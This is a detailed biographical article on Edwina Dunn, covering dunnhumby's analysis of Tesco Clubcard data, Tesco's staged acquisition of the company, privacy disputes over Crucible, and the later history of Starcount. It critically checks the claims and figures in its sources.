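# Edwina Dunn: from dunnhumby and Tesco Clubcard to the UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

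## Founding, building and selling dunnhumby

Edwina Dunn (born 1958) is a British entrepreneur who became known and wealthy through her work with shopping data. In 1989 she and her husband, the mathematician Clive Humby, founded dunnhumby, which analysed what customers of the supermarket chain Tesco bought, using data from its loyalty card, Clubcard. She was dunnhumby's chief executive for more than twenty years. From 2018 to 2023 she sat on the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an expert body the UK government set up to advise it on data and artificial intelligence, and was its interim chair at the end of that period.

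Dunn's career in retail data was relevant to the CDEI's board because much of the public argument about AI concerns what an organisation may infer about people from records of their behaviour, and what it owes them in return. She had dealt with these questions commercially since the 1990s, using the records of millions of households, and had held a government post with a data brief before the CDEI existed. She is not an AI researcher, and Humby was the technical partner at dunnhumby, but she could offer long experience of running a business on other people's data.

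| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | CACI, London: marketing assistant, later vice-president of marketing |
| 1989–2011 | dunnhumby: co-founder and chief executive |
| 2011–2013 | dunnhumby: non-executive director |
| 2012 or 2013–2016 | HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority: non-executive director |
| From 2013 | Purple Seven, a theatre-audience analytics company: investor and director |
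| From 2013 or 2014 | Starcount, a consumer-data company: chief executive |
| 2014–2017 | Your Life, a campaign for science and maths in schools: chair |
| Mid-2010s onwards | The Female Lead, a non-profit that promotes female role models: founder and chair |
| 2018–2023 | CDEI: board member, latterly interim chair |

Most accounts of the early years are based on interviews Dunn gave after the company had succeeded. They sometimes differ from one another and from Tesco's accounts.

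### What shops knew before loyalty cards

A loyalty card rewards a shopper for spending and lets the retailer link purchases to one household over time. When the shopper presents the card at the till, the system attaches its number to the receipt and the spending earns vouchers. The card is valuable to the retailer mainly because of this link. Besides knowing that it sold four hundred jars of coffee on Saturday, the shop can see whether the same household bought coffee last month, what else was in the basket, and whether that household has stopped coming. In its *Annual Review and Summary Financial Statement 2001* (2001), Tesco reported 10 million Clubcard members, who could spend their vouchers in store or on travel and leisure deals.

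Before 1990, British retailers knew how much of each product they sold but not which combinations people bought, and no national chain was properly collecting and analysing its sales data, according to the BBC's 2014 profile of Dunn and Humby, *The couple who helped transform the way we shop*. Dunn recalled in the profile that "data was thrown away in those days". In a statement that Retail Week printed when she announced her departure in 2010, she said most companies had once regarded customer data as "a drain on IT systems". She had some interest in drawing a sharp contrast, but businesses that wanted to know about their customers in the 1980s did mostly have to guess from where those customers lived, which was the kind of work Dunn had trained in.

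### Census data at CACI

Dunn joined the London arm of CACI, an American data-analysis company, in 1980, a year after graduating in geography. She worked there with small-area statistics from the national census, according to the biography accompanying *Business needs to open their doors to inspire young people*, a post on the blog of UKCES, the government's skills commission. The census office published totals for small districts, typically of 15 to 150 households, rather than individual returns.

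CACI's main product, ACORN, sorted those districts into types of neighbourhood. Humby, who had been at the company since 1976, was one of ACORN's three architects. He was also the first to connect postcodes with census geography, according to the University of Sheffield's *Clive Humby*, his profile as a visiting professor. This gave the census a commercial use, because a business with only a customer's address could now look up its neighbourhood type and make a fair guess at income, family size and spending. The method's weakness is that everyone in a district gets the same label, whether they are a student lodger or a retired surgeon.

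Totals for fifteen households can also reveal who people are. If a table shows one widower over eighty, the neighbours know who he is. The census office therefore masked the returns by barnardisation, which usually means randomly adding one, subtracting one or changing nothing in each cell of a local table. The errors largely cancel out over many districts, so the data still show what a neighbourhood is like, but nobody can be certain that a count of one represents a real person. UKCES describes this masking as key to the success of ACORN and of Mosaic, a similar product from the credit-data company Experian.

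Dunn thus learned marketing on data from which the census office had already removed the individuals. Clubcard, by contrast, was meant to follow single households. She told Brown (2010), in *Cashing in, the couple who dreamed up Tesco Clubcard*, that all of dunnhumby's information was anonymised before use. This does protect households, but less than the census office's approach does, because a year of one family's shopping is still a record of that family without the name.

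### The start at home

Humby, who ran CACI's market-analysis division in Europe, resigned because he wanted his own business. CACI dismissed Dunn the same day. The couple had a large mortgage and no longer had salaries. Dunn told LondonLovesBusiness in *Meet the Clubcard pioneers who sold their company to Tesco for £93m* (2013) that she was motivated partly by fear and partly by anger, because she wanted to show that she had not deserved to lose her job.

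They needed a backer. Several investors came forward, but all wanted 51% of the company, either immediately or after three years, and the couple saw no point in surviving three years only to lose control. Geoff Squires, who had run the software company Oracle in the UK, put in £250,000 on a handshake for a minority stake. The company was registered on 24 May 1989, so it started before 1990, the year the BBC chronology implies. It was called Dunn Humby Associates until 2000. For the first 18 months, the founders worked from their home in Chiswick, west London, to save rent.

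Dunn told LondonLovesBusiness that the founders expected to live mainly on education and training, but turned to analysis because training would not have met the financial targets in their business plan. Their first analyses used ten years of old census data to compare spending in expensive City flats and in low-income tower blocks. It was only after this that they thought of using a client's own customer records to distinguish one customer from another. The University of Sheffield profile gives a more flattering and probably less accurate account, in which they recognised from the outset that the future lay in the transactions of individual consumers and founded the company to pursue that idea.

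dunnhumby's first client was Booker, a food wholesaler. According to the BBC profile, dunnhumby studied Booker's sales in depth and told it exactly what its customers were buying, which helped it improve its distribution. Another early client, the telephone company Mercury Communications, had ten separate computer systems and could not tell how often any one customer used them. dunnhumby wrote tools to match the records, and Dunn recalls that Mercury saw the point only when it learned how much its customers were worth. BMW became a client later. The Mercury work was good preparation for Clubcard, because both projects had to link many records to the same customer.

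Humby handled software and data, while Dunn was chief executive and ran the business from day to day. She describes her role as commercial, building relationships with partners and clients. Nina Hampson, a senior analyst on the Tesco account in the late 1990s, told Brown that Dunn was responsible for strategy and Humby for innovation. By either account, profiles that credit Dunn with inventing dunnhumby's statistical methods are mistaken, because her role was to build the company that sold them.

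### Who paid, and for what

In 1994 Tesco asked dunnhumby to make sense of the data from its Clubcard trial. After the founders presented to the Tesco board, Tesco gave them a long-term contract. The BBC explains that Tesco paid dunnhumby an annual fee and a share of the proceeds from selling what it was learning about shoppers to suppliers such as Coca-Cola. The share was much more lucrative than the fee.

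A manufacturer knows how many cases it has delivered to a supermarket but not who bought the products, which it could learn from the Clubcard data. Supplier income could also grow with every brand on the shelves, whereas the fee came from one customer, and the same data served all the suppliers. By August 2010, when Brown reported on the company, dunnhumby had a turnover of £199m and an operating profit of £53m, about 27% of turnover. Dunn told LondonLovesBusiness that it had taken her and Humby nearly ten years to make any money.

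Dunnhumby's staff grew fast, but not as fast as Dunn has claimed. She told the BBC that the Tesco contract took the staff from 30 to 70 "immediately", and that the number then more than doubled every year. That rate cannot have lasted long, because it would have taken the company past a thousand people within four years, and Hampson remembers a close-knit team of about 60 in the late 1990s. Brown gives 1,237 employees in 2010, and the University of Sheffield says the company reached more than 1,500 people in 30 countries. An increase from 70 to 1,237 in fifteen years is roughly a fifth more staff each year.

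Much of that growth had to come from abroad. Dunn said that dunnhumby never got to work with anyone else in the UK, because Tesco's position was so strong. She must have meant other retailers, since Retail Week names Cadbury and Vodafone among dunnhumby's clients in 2010. Overseas supermarkets did not compete with Tesco at home, and Tesco introduced the founders to some of its international contacts. The most important partner was the American grocer Kroger. Kroger and dunnhumby's American arm had been equal partners since 2002, according to Supermarket News' *Dunnhumby Founders Stepping Down* (2010), and the venture's own clients included PepsiCo, Kellogg, Kraft and Procter & Gamble. As with Tesco, the retailer supplied the data and the brands paid to learn from it. Dunn says the company entered a joint venture with every retailer it took on after that. Later partners included the Casino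 chain in France and Home Depot in the United States, and dunnhumby eventually worked with more than 30 large grocers.

### Tesco buys the company in stages

If Dunn's account is right, Tesco became an owner almost by accident. Around 1999 or 2000, a South African media company, Primedia, bought out Squires and pressed for a stock-market flotation during the dotcom boom. The founders did not believe the revenue projections and feared having to exchange their shares for shares in the floated group. Relations soured. The founders told Tesco they needed another shareholder, and Tesco offered to buy the stake itself.

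Dunn said she and Humby would give up more of their equity only if dunnhumby got the licence to Tesco's customer data. This was shrewd, because the founders meant to sell their remaining shares one day, and an analysis company with no rights in the data it analyses is worth little once its client leaves.

Tesco's first stake in dunnhumby was 53%. The BBC says Tesco bought it in 2002, but Retail Week and The Grocer, both writing in 2010, say 2001. Tesco's accounts for the year to 23 February 2002 list dunnhumby as a 53% joint venture, so the BBC's date is correct only if the purchase took place between 1 January and 23 February of that year. 2001 is much more likely.

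Tesco's *Annual report 2007* (2007) records that on 19 April 2006 Tesco bought a further 31% of dunnhumby for £30m in cash, which raised its holding to 84% and turned the joint venture into a subsidiary. That price valued the whole company at about £97m. On the same day the other shareholders agreed to sell their remaining shares in two tranches by 2011, at their value when each sale fell due, so the founders would receive more for their last shares if the business improved.

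By August 2010 Tesco held 90%, so it had already bought the first tranche, about 6%. Tesco paid £48m for the last 10%, which values the whole company at £480m, about five times its value less than five years earlier. Decision Marketing's *Dunn and Humby finally exit* dates this sale to the end of 2010, while the University of Sheffield gives 2011. Tesco still owned 90% when The Grocer reported that autumn that the founders would leave, so the final sale cannot have come much before the end of the year. The later date may reflect the change of chief executive in March 2011.

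The founders' total proceeds are usually given as £93m, which Decision Marketing notes is their own estimate. LondonLovesBusiness gives the same sum as the price Tesco paid for the whole company. That is hard to believe, because the £30m paid in 2006 and the £48m paid in 2010 already come to £78m, which would leave only £15m for the original 53% and the 6% in between. A figure of £96m is also given for the last stake alone, but it is double the reported price of that stake and looks like another version of the total. The couple also received dividends, including their share of a £17m payout in August 2010.

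That same month Dunn told Brown that she and Humby had "no plans to do anything else or go anywhere else", and talked of reaching a turnover of $1bn. Ten weeks later, on 27 October, dunnhumby announced that both were stepping back. In later interviews she said that they had always intended to sell. The 2006 agreement, with its 2011 deadline, supports that account, and chief executives often make remarks like the one she made in August shortly before an announcement. She later explained that she was tired, and that further success would have meant doing the same thing again in another country.

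Simon Hay, Dunn's first full-time hire, took over as chief executive on 1 March 2011, the date Supermarket News gave when the company announced the succession. Dunn and Humby stayed on as non-executive directors until early 2013, when Hay confirmed they were "no longer involved in the business".

dunnhumby still belongs to Tesco, which in its *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2021* (2021) called it "a wholly-owned data science subsidiary". In 2026 it sells data analysis to retailers and their suppliers around the world, and in June it published an opinion paper on AI-powered decision-making in shops, as Retail Times' *dunnhumby launches Retail:Vision, a blueprint for connected, AI-powered retail decision-making* (2026) reported.

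## How Tesco Clubcard data was analysed and used

### The trial and the board meeting

Tesco was already testing Clubcard when it brought in dunnhumby. In 1993 Terry Leahy, then its head of marketing, asked a team under Grant Harrison to look into loyalty cards. Harrison visited supermarkets in the United States and Sweden to see what a retailer could do with a customer database linked to a card, according to his post reported in Decision Marketing's *DunnHumby’s role in launch of Clubcard ‘exaggerated’*. By November 1993 the trade magazine Campaign had reported swipe cards in three Tesco stores, as quoted in *Scoring Points*, a book on Clubcard (Humby, Hunt and Phillips, 2008).

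Dunn says the trial covered nine stores, as she also told Townsend (2006) in *The 'Cracker' of Clubcards*. At the launch, Nicholson-Lord (1995) reported 14 stores and 250,000 cardholders in *Tesco offers loyalty bonus with discount card*. The figures are consistent if the trial grew from three stores in late 1993 to nine when dunnhumby saw the data in 1994, and to 14 by the end of that year.

dunnhumby first approached Tesco at the end of 1993, and Tesco told it to go away, according to The Retail Bulletin's *Celebrating a data revolutionary*. Harrison later heard Humby speak at a conference and gave the company some of the trial data. Tesco was returning 1% of cardholders' spending to them and expected to spend £100m on rewards, so it needed to know whether the rewards brought in new business. Dunn says that after three months' work dunnhumby showed "conclusively" that people came back more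 often and bought more. She gives no figures, and this is hard to prove. Tesco had no record of what a household bought before it joined, and the keenest joiners were probably people who already shopped there a lot.

The board presentation has become a company legend. After a long silence the chairman, Ian MacLaurin, said it scared him that the analysts knew more about his customers after three months than he did after thirty years. Dunn was probably not in the room, although the BBC says both founders presented. She told Brown that she remembered Humby ringing her about the meeting, and Mesure (2003), in *Loyalty card costs Tesco £1bn of profits*, writes that MacLaurin was addressing "the men in charge of the trial".

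Dunn told the BBC that Tesco's IT department had quoted £50m and three years for the national rollout, and that dunnhumby had quoted £250,000 and ten weeks. These figures are her recollections, twenty years later, of a contest her company won. MoneyWeek's *How Edwina Dunn and Clive Humby launched the Clubcard* also gives the £50m figure, but as Tesco's estimate for the card as a whole.

The two quotes can hardly have been for the same job. Marketing Week's *Is Tesco's trump card a long-term loser?* (September 1995) put the cost of the launch at £10m in operating costs and another £50m in vouchers over the first year. On those figures, £250,000 might have paid for the analysis, but not for the scheme. Dunn explains the gap by saying that Tesco meant to process all the data and dunnhumby only a tenth of it. Even if costs fall in proportion to the data, that accounts for only a tenfold difference,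 and her two prices differ by a factor of 200.

Tesco launched the card nationally on 13 February 1995 and had five million cardholders within two months, as Champ (1995) reported in *Tesco's club card comes up trumps*. Tim Mason, who ran the launch for Tesco, says in *Using data to create an emotional connection* that within days Tesco could match 70% of its sales to individual members, and that the first voucher mailing raised like-for-like sales (those excluding new stores) by £17.8m.

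### What a sample can measure

Dunn told the BBC that a 10% sample of the data still gave between 95% and 99% accuracy. She did not specify what was that accurate, which matters because the error in a sample depends on how rare the thing being counted is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Tesco has a million baskets and an analyst draws 100,000 of them at random. If a share *p* of baskets contains a product and the sample has *n* baskets, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For butter, in 5% of baskets, the margin is about 0.14 percentage points, a relative error of about 3%, which is within Dunn's range. For a spice in 0.1% of baskets, the margin is only 0.02 points, but that is about 20% of the spice's share. The relative error depends almost entirely on how many sampled baskets contain the product, which is about 5,000 for butter and 100 for the spice.

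The same arithmetic applies to single stores. Simon Hay, who worked on the early data, told Computer Weekly's *Clubcard at 30* that a 1% sample was enough to count all Tesco's shoppers on a Saturday, but one store needed a 10% sample. If a store has 20,000 baskets in a week, a 10% sample contains 2,000, and about 100 of those include butter. The error for butter is then as large as it was for the spice.

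Sampling worked well for popular products and for whole departments across the chain, but badly for slow sellers in one branch. Marketing Week asked in 1995 why Tesco needed data on six million people when opinion pollsters manage with a few thousand. This was a fair criticism of the market research, and dunnhumby was already sampling. But Tesco could not use a sample to choose which coupons to post to each household, because that required the household's own record.

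Dunn also recalls that the early analysis could compare frozen food with fresh, but not Coke with Pepsi. The more likely reason is that the computers could not handle records of individual products. Sampling is unlikely to explain it, since both drinks sell in huge numbers. Champ reported in April 1995 that Tesco was checking which areas of the store each cardholder had bought from, such as wines or the meat counter. As computers improved, dunnhumby began analysing all the data every day, down to individual products.

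### Sorting shoppers and products

In October 2004, Joel Hopwood presented dunnhumby's methods at the University of Parma. His slides give the fullest public description of how the company worked. According to *Winning with retailer data* (Hopwood, 2004), Clubcard holders then accounted for 82% of Tesco's sales.

The first step was to make billions of rows of data manageable, by sampling and by segmentation, which means sorting customers into a few groups by what they buy. Hopwood lists three segmentations:

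- lifestyle, from price-sensitive shoppers to those who buy convenience and finer foods
- life stage, from young adults to pensioners
- loyalty to Tesco, from "gone-away" to loyal

Each household has a place in all three, so a pensioner couple might be both thrifty and drifting away.

Harrison says that in the first six months dunnhumby grouped customers by how recently they had shopped, how often they came and how much they spent. Grouping them by lifestyle was harder, because a till records what people buy rather than their tastes. An extract from *Scoring Points* in Chief Marketer's *Loyalty’s Royalty* explains the solution, which the team called the rolling ball.

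The team wanted to rate some 45,000 products on 20 scales, such as fat content, price and how "adventurous" the product was. Rating them by hand would have taken 900,000 judgements (the book puts it at 1.2 million). Instead, analysts picked a few products that were plainly adventurous, such as extra virgin olive oil and the ingredients for Malaysian curries, and looked at what else their buyers bought. They removed products that everyone buys, like milk and bananas, and gave the rest an "adventurous" score. Then they repeated the process from the larger set, giving lower scores to products added later. They stopped when the newly added products looked more "fresh" than "adventurous". Once every product had its scores, the team could score each household from its purchases and group similar households together. After six months it had 13 groups.

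The analysts supplied the word "adventurous". The data show only that certain products tend to sell to the same people, and a household may buy olive oil for reasons unrelated to adventure.

Hopwood also describes a measure of substitutability, which treats two products as substitutes if the same households buy both over time but not together. A family that buys digestives one week and rich tea biscuits the next is probably choosing between them. Applying the measure to a whole category produces a tree of choices. In some parts of the biscuit tree, shoppers chose first by type, in others by pack size, and in others between a brand and Tesco's own label. Products with few substitutes got a high "uniqueness score".

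This was useful because shelf space is limited. If Tesco drops a biscuit with close substitutes, most of its buyers will pick another, but if it drops a unique one, they may go to another shop for it. The measure can be misleading, because a household that alternates between two biscuits may be buying whichever is on offer.

dunnhumby then ranked the products in each category for the shelf. The ranking combined penetration (how many households buy the product at all), loyalty to the product, and what Hopwood calls "Tesco loyal spend", presumably the money that Tesco's loyal customers spend on it. A slow seller could thus keep its place if the right people bought it faithfully. Tesco planned to go further and fit the range in each store to local buying habits, in place of shelf plans drawn up at head office, according to Mitchell (2002), in *Consumer power is on the cards in Tesco plan*.

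Computer Weekly later reported that Clubcard data helped Tesco create Tesco Metro, its town-centre format, but the data is unlikely to have given Tesco the idea. Tesco already had more than a dozen Metro stores by September 1995, seven months after Clubcard's launch, according to figures in The Independent's *Tesco increases its lead in food wars*. Clubcard may have helped Tesco to run them.

### Coupons and the Pampers programme

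Clubcard members received a statement every quarter with their reward vouchers and a set of coupons for particular products. dunnhumby chose the coupons based on the household's last 26 weeks of purchases. Mesure reports that of every six coupons, four were for things the household already bought and two were for related items. In the Chief Marketer interview, Humby claimed that a mailing to ten million homes had nearly four million versions. These versions combined a much smaller stock of offers in different ways, according to the household's place in six or seven segmentations.

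Suppliers paid to put coupons in the mailing, and their aims sometimes differed from Tesco's. Dunn says that Coca-Cola wanted to send coupons to Pepsi buyers, but that dunnhumby refused and let brands target only their existing customers.

Hopwood's main case is a loyalty programme for Pampers nappies. It targeted a core group of about 200,000 households that were loyal to Tesco but bought many of their nappies elsewhere, and for whom Pampers made up less than 70% of the nappies they needed. Over twelve months, these households were to get direct mail, offers with their statements and coupons at the till, meant to make them spend more on Pampers.

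To pick these households, dunnhumby had to estimate what they bought from other shops. Humby told Chief Marketer that the general approach was to work out what a household of that size must consume, subtract what Tesco sells it, and assume that the rest is bought elsewhere. This should work quite well for nappies, because babies' needs are predictable. The 70% threshold is harder to reconcile with Dunn's rule about rival brands. A household that buys some Pampers is an existing customer, but much of the extra spending would have to be diverted from other makes of nappy.

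The text of the slides gives no measured result for the programme, yet Hopwood goes straight on to claim that loyalty-card data gives "a near-perfect view of effectiveness". dunnhumby could have run a good test by withholding the offers from a random part of the target group and using the card data to compare what the two sets of families bought. Without such a comparison, a rise in Pampers sales might only mean that the babies were using more nappies.

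### The privacy objection

Hopwood also shows how much the data could reveal about one household. His example, "Mr and Mrs Green", are traditional shoppers whose children have left home. Their loyalty to Tesco is lapsing, and they are "trying to give up smoking".

He does not explain how dunnhumby would know this. Presumably the Greens stop buying cigarettes and start buying nicotine gum. When people joined Clubcard, Tesco asked for their name, sex, address, and the number and ages of people at home, according to The Independent's *Welcome to your over-friendly supermarket*. It did not ask the Greens whether they smoked. The inference might be wrong, since they could now be buying cigarettes at the corner shop and have bought the gum for a guest. If it is right, Tesco has learned something about their health that they may not have told their friends.

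Anonymisation, Dunn's answer to such worries, works for market research, where nobody needs to know who the Greens are. But to post them a coupon, somebody must link the inference to their address again.

Other cases supported this worry. Times Higher Education's *Brenda's loyalty lays her private life secrets open* (2004) reported that two academics, Andrew Smith and Leigh Sparks, had studied one anonymised shopper's record from a single store's card. They inferred that she was large, short-sighted, trying to lose weight and in a long-term relationship. The same year, The Ecologist's *Every little helps*, a hostile article, said that staff wrongly suspected a Tesco customer of stealing a scarf, that Tesco found her address through her card account, and that the police came to her door.

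The sharpest criticism concerned Crucible, another dunnhumby product. In September 2005 the Guardian reported on this database, which dunnhumby marketed as holding details of "every consumer in the UK at their home address". The article's opening, which Zeus News reposted, listed Sky, Orange and Gillette among the companies buying access. Crucible included people who had never shopped at Tesco. It drew on the electoral roll and on data from companies such as Experian, Claritas and Equifax, according to *UK supermarket Tesco sells personal data* (2005), a summary by the digital-rights group EDRi. One of the Guardian's reporters had also asked Tesco for her own Clubcard data. After a year of shopping, her data ran to two pages, which she received after four months and an appeal to the Information Commissioner, the data-protection regulator.

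Tesco replied that Clubcard complied fully with the Data Protection Act and that it sold data to third parties only in aggregate. This may well have been true, and it is consistent with Tesco's 1995 promise not to pass on cardholders' names and addresses. But the reply did not address the complaint about Crucible, that a Tesco subsidiary was using other sources to profile people who had not signed up for anything.

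A year later Dunn told Townsend that customers get angrier "when they are ignored". She accepted that people were right to be nervous about wrong or badly managed data, but thought they were far more nervous than the reality justified. In the same article Leigh Rengger, who ran loyalty at Sainsbury's, argued that customers have a choice because anyone who objects can stop using the card. That argument is reasonable for a card that returns 1% of spending, but it has weakened since because Tesco now reserves many of its lower prices for members. Big Issue found bananas at £1 with a Clubcard and £1.55 without. The argument also never applied to people in Crucible who had no card.

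### How new and how effective the card was

Tesco was the first leading British supermarket chain to launch a loyalty card nationwide, as Nicholson-Lord wrote at the time. The BBC calls Clubcard the world's first supermarket loyalty card, but Ukrop's, a chain in Virginia, launched a card programme in 1987. It was the first in the United States, according to Progressive Grocer's *100 Years of Food Retailing*, and Ukrop's later sent households coupons based on their own purchases, as Supermarket News reported. In Britain, Sainsbury's had run a Saver Card in some stores since 1992, according to *Sainsbury profits slip by pounds 97m* (Cope, 1996), and a Co-op card in Bury first got Leahy interested.

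The BBC also says the founders' work doubled Tesco's market share in little more than a year, while Dunn says it took just under three years. Published figures show much less growth. *Tesco stays top grocer with profit of pounds 681m* (Cope, 1996) gives Tesco's own figures as 12% before the launch and 13.6% a year later. The research firm AGB, which reported higher shares because it measured a narrower market, had Tesco at 20.5% in June 1995 (Benady, *Hiked spend fails to lift Sainsbury’s market share*) and 22.0% in July 1996 (Marketing Week, *Sainsbury’s starts a fightback*, 1996). Danaher's *Sir Terry Leahy* puts Tesco's share at only about 20% in February 1997. The doubling claim may have come from comparing a "before" figure from one series with an "after" figure from the other.

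Clubcard probably helped Tesco overtake Sainsbury's in 1995, but it was not the only cause. Tesco had bought 57 stores from the Scottish chain William Low the year before, and their sales rose by 25% after conversion. Tesco had also improved its service, with a promise to open more checkouts when queues formed. Terry Hunt, whose agency worked on the card, told Mesure that Clubcard had raised like-for-like sales by 3%.

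That is a good return on a 1% discount, but it is far below Dunn's estimate that Clubcard and dunnhumby brought Tesco an extra £60bn of sales over ten years. Tesco's sales were £13bn in the year after the launch. Even if annual sales had averaged double that over the decade, 3% of the total would be less than £8bn.

### Who made Clubcard

Harrison, who ran the project, wrote just before Clubcard's thirtieth anniversary in 2025 that dunnhumby did not design the card, though it "did a great job of data analysis". He was publicly disputing the claim, often made in profiles, that the couple invented it. He credited the scheme to Leahy and the Tesco board, a very small marketing team and Tesco's IT staff, and named several outside suppliers. Evans Hunt Scott, Hunt's direct-marketing agency, handled communications with members, while other companies made the trial cards, printed the mailings and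 got the scanning to work.

Jon Ingall, a former head of Evans Hunt Scott, wrote more bluntly that he was sick of reading that Dunn had invented Clubcard single-handedly, and that he did not recall her being particularly involved. Ingall worked for another supplier with its own claim to credit, and he might have seen little of Dunn while she ran the analysis company. Still, his memory fits with the phone call after the board meeting and the way the couple divided the work.

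Dunn agrees with Harrison that dunnhumby did not invent Clubcard, so there is less of a dispute on the main point than the headlines suggest. "We didn't invent it, we made it work," she told The Retail Bulletin. "Made it work" is generous to dunnhumby, since the cards were already working at the tills when it arrived. But its analysis helped persuade the board to launch the card nationally, and for years afterwards the company turned the records into information Tesco could use.

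Much of the popular story comes from *Scoring Points*, first published in 2003. Clive Humby wrote it with Hunt and the business journalist Tim Phillips, so Humby and Hunt were describing the success of their own companies' work. Dunn appears in the book but did not co-write it.

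## Starcount, The Female Lead and other public roles

### Theatre tickets

Dunn and Humby started a new company while they were still non-executive directors of dunnhumby. It was registered as Humby & Dunn Ventures on 23 March 2012, became H&D Ventures that July and was eventually renamed Starcount Insights, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for STARCOUNT INSIGHTS LTD (08004810)*. The pair then spent a year looking for data about people's lives outside the supermarket. Dunn told Research Live, in *Finding the right audience*, that there were few good sources.

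Dunn and Clive Humby began by putting a seven-figure sum into Purple Seven, a company that analysed theatre box-office records, in May 2013, according to Daily Research News' *dunnhumby Founders Buy Stake in Theatre Analytics Firm* (2013). Research Live's *H&D Ventures books into theatre analytics* reports that Purple Seven analysed the records of about 19 million people and had links to around three-quarters of UK venues. Theatre tickets are in some ways better evidence of taste than groceries, because going to the theatre is optional.

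Pooling records from many venues also solved a problem that dunnhumby had faced with nappies, where it had to estimate what Tesco's customers bought in other shops. A single theatre cannot tell whether a regular who stops booking has lost interest or now goes to another theatre, but records from both theatres can show which. Interacció's *Analysis of box office data across the whole of the UK 2013* (2013) reports a study of 30 months of transactions, which suggested that venues were treating millions of people as inactive when they had switched to other venues. The study also found that 2.5% of customers produced nearly a quarter of ticket revenue.

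Dunn hoped to tell each theatregoer about "the one show that you would like the most". This is much harder than choosing grocery coupons, because many theatregoers buy only a few tickets a year, while a household that shops every week leaves a long record in six months. Some people in the theatre business disliked hearing from the couple that the arts had fallen behind. Huntrods, quoted by Love in *Putting the Spotlight on the Audience*, replied that theatres understood their audiences better than other industries did, and that their digital advertising often earned twice the average return. The American arts consultancy TRG Arts acquired Purple Seven in December 2021, after the two had worked together for a year (ArtsProfessional, *Purple Seven acquired by TRG Arts*).

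### Joining Starcount

Drew Thomson, a former chief executive of Airmiles, and Paul Morrison, who had helped to launch the music festival T in the Park, founded Starcount in 2011. It collected data from eleven social networks and published daily charts of the most popular stars and brands. In August 2013 it announced that it was buying Dunn and Humby's H&D Ventures for an undisclosed sum, according to Daily Research News' *Starcount Buys Dunn/Humby's H&D Ventures* (2013). Dunn and Humby received a "significant minority equity stake" and seats on the board. In Research Live's *Dunn and Humby join Starcount*, Dunn said she joined because even Facebook and Twitter understood only the users of their own networks.

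Dunn later gave the opposite account, saying "We acquired Starcount" in Starcount's *The Lady and the Data*, an interview whose introduction dates the takeover to 2012. The reports from 2013 are better evidence of the original deal, but the company records show how the later version could have arisen. H&D Ventures took the name Starcount Insights in October 2013, so the later Starcount Insights was legally the company the couple had registered in 2012. Thomson joined its board that month and left the following July, according to Companies House. By November 2014 Dunn was chief executive. Endole's *Starcount Insights Ltd* lists both her and Humby among the people who controlled the company, so they seem to have joined as minority shareholders and later gained control.

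Former colleagues from Tesco also joined Starcount. Terry Leahy, who had ordered the original study of loyalty cards, invested in February 2014 as part of a $10m funding round and became chairman of the company's client council (Macleod, 2014, *Former Tesco CEO Sir Terry Leahy joins Starcount board*). Tim Mason, who had run the Clubcard launch, joined the group's board in 2017. Marks & Spencer hired Starcount to overhaul its Sparks loyalty card, according to a press report that Starcount quoted.

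### What a follow shows

Dunn's case for Starcount started from a limit of her earlier work. Grocers have excellent data because people buy food every week and tend to buy the same things, but carmakers and banks have far less. In Starcount's *dunnhumby 30th Anniversary Interview with Clive and Edwina*, she called dunnhumby's approach "rear view mirror". Starcount was supposed to use what people loved to predict what they would want next.

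Starcount inferred this mainly from the accounts people followed. Most people on social media post little, so an analyst who studies only posts will miss them, but the accounts they follow still reveal something about them. Starcount's *Connect emotionally with customers* (2021), a set of slides for clients, puts the share of users who post little at 86%.

Starcount picked about 400,000 "defining accounts", presumably ones, such as a rugby club's or a charity's, whose followers have something in common. It covered 1.3 billion people worldwide, who followed 50 accounts on average. It grouped them by interests and by broader "mindsets" such as "house-proud" or "risk-averse". Humby spoke of 150 passions and 15 mindsets at an October 2018 event described in Starcount's *This is the future of customer acquisition, declares Clive Humby*. His example was toothpaste, which one person buys out of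 brand loyalty and another for whiter teeth. Models then estimated how likely people in each of 1.8 million UK postcodes were to have a given interest, so clients could choose where to send leaflets or rent poster sites.

With this last step, Dunn returned to the kind of neighbourhood marketing she had learned at CACI. Starcount profiled 30 million people in the UK, or about 17 per postcode, and a postcode score is the same for everyone in that postcode.

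The figures in the slides also need careful reading. They list 882,206 postcodes that "care" about the RSPCA, 847,566 that care about a vegan cause and 958,901 that care about DIY, each roughly half of all postcodes. It is unlikely that people on half the streets in Britain care much about veganism, so the model probably marked every postcode that scored above average. The figure for renewable energy is identical to the RSPCA's, which looks like a copying error. One slide gives the share of the UK that engages with a cause as 15%, but the 4.5 million people counted are 15% of those Starcount profiled and about 7% of the population.

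A follow is also weaker evidence than a purchase in one respect, because it costs nothing. Someone can follow Ferrari for ten years without being able to afford one. Dunn may be right that follows reveal motives that receipts don't, but follows could easily be worse for predicting what people will pay for. In its slides, Starcount claims £2.9m a month in extra sales for a large UK retailer, and says the retailer kept 60% of customers who had looked likely to leave. It mentions no comparison group, and some of those customers would have stayed anyway.

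The people in Starcount's data had not signed up for anything with the company. Critics had made the same complaint about dunnhumby's Crucible database. Starcount responded by selling results for groups and postcodes instead of named individuals, which reduces the intrusion but does not give people a choice about being in the data.

### The end of the first Starcount

Leahy, Mason and three other directors left the group's board on 2 November 2018, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for STARCOUNT GROUP LIMITED (10024923)*. In the year to March 2019, Starcount Insights' net assets fell 88% to £243,000, and its liabilities more than doubled to £2.83m. The company had 45 employees.

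Rowena Humby, previously chief product officer, joined the board as chief executive in December 2019. Dunn probably became chair around then. She was no longer chair by May 2021, when the presenter of *Jazz Shaper* (2021), a Mishcon de Reya radio interview, introduced her as Starcount's former chair. Other sources are less reliable on when she was chair, and one published timeline lists her as joining in that role in 2012.

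Starcount Insights went into voluntary liquidation in October 2020. Endole lists a declaration of solvency, in which directors state that a company can pay its debts in full, so this was not a bankruptcy. The company was dissolved in February 2022, and Starcount Group three weeks later.

The business carried on under another company, Rhomu Limited. ICO's *Rhomu Limited* records that it joined the data-protection register on 14 October 2020, two weeks before the liquidator was appointed, with Starcount as its other name. Starcount's *Our Heritage* names Rowena Humby and Michael Reed as co-founders and credits the original idea to Dunn and Clive Humby, but does not mention Thomson or Morrison. Starcount was still trading in February 2026, when it announced a partnership with SQREEM.

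Starcount set out to go beyond purchase data, but it now licenses such data from suppliers. Its *Privacy Policy* lists open-banking data, which records what people spend from their bank accounts, along with demographic data and clients' own records. The main remaining reference to social media is a passing mention of "our Twitter data set".

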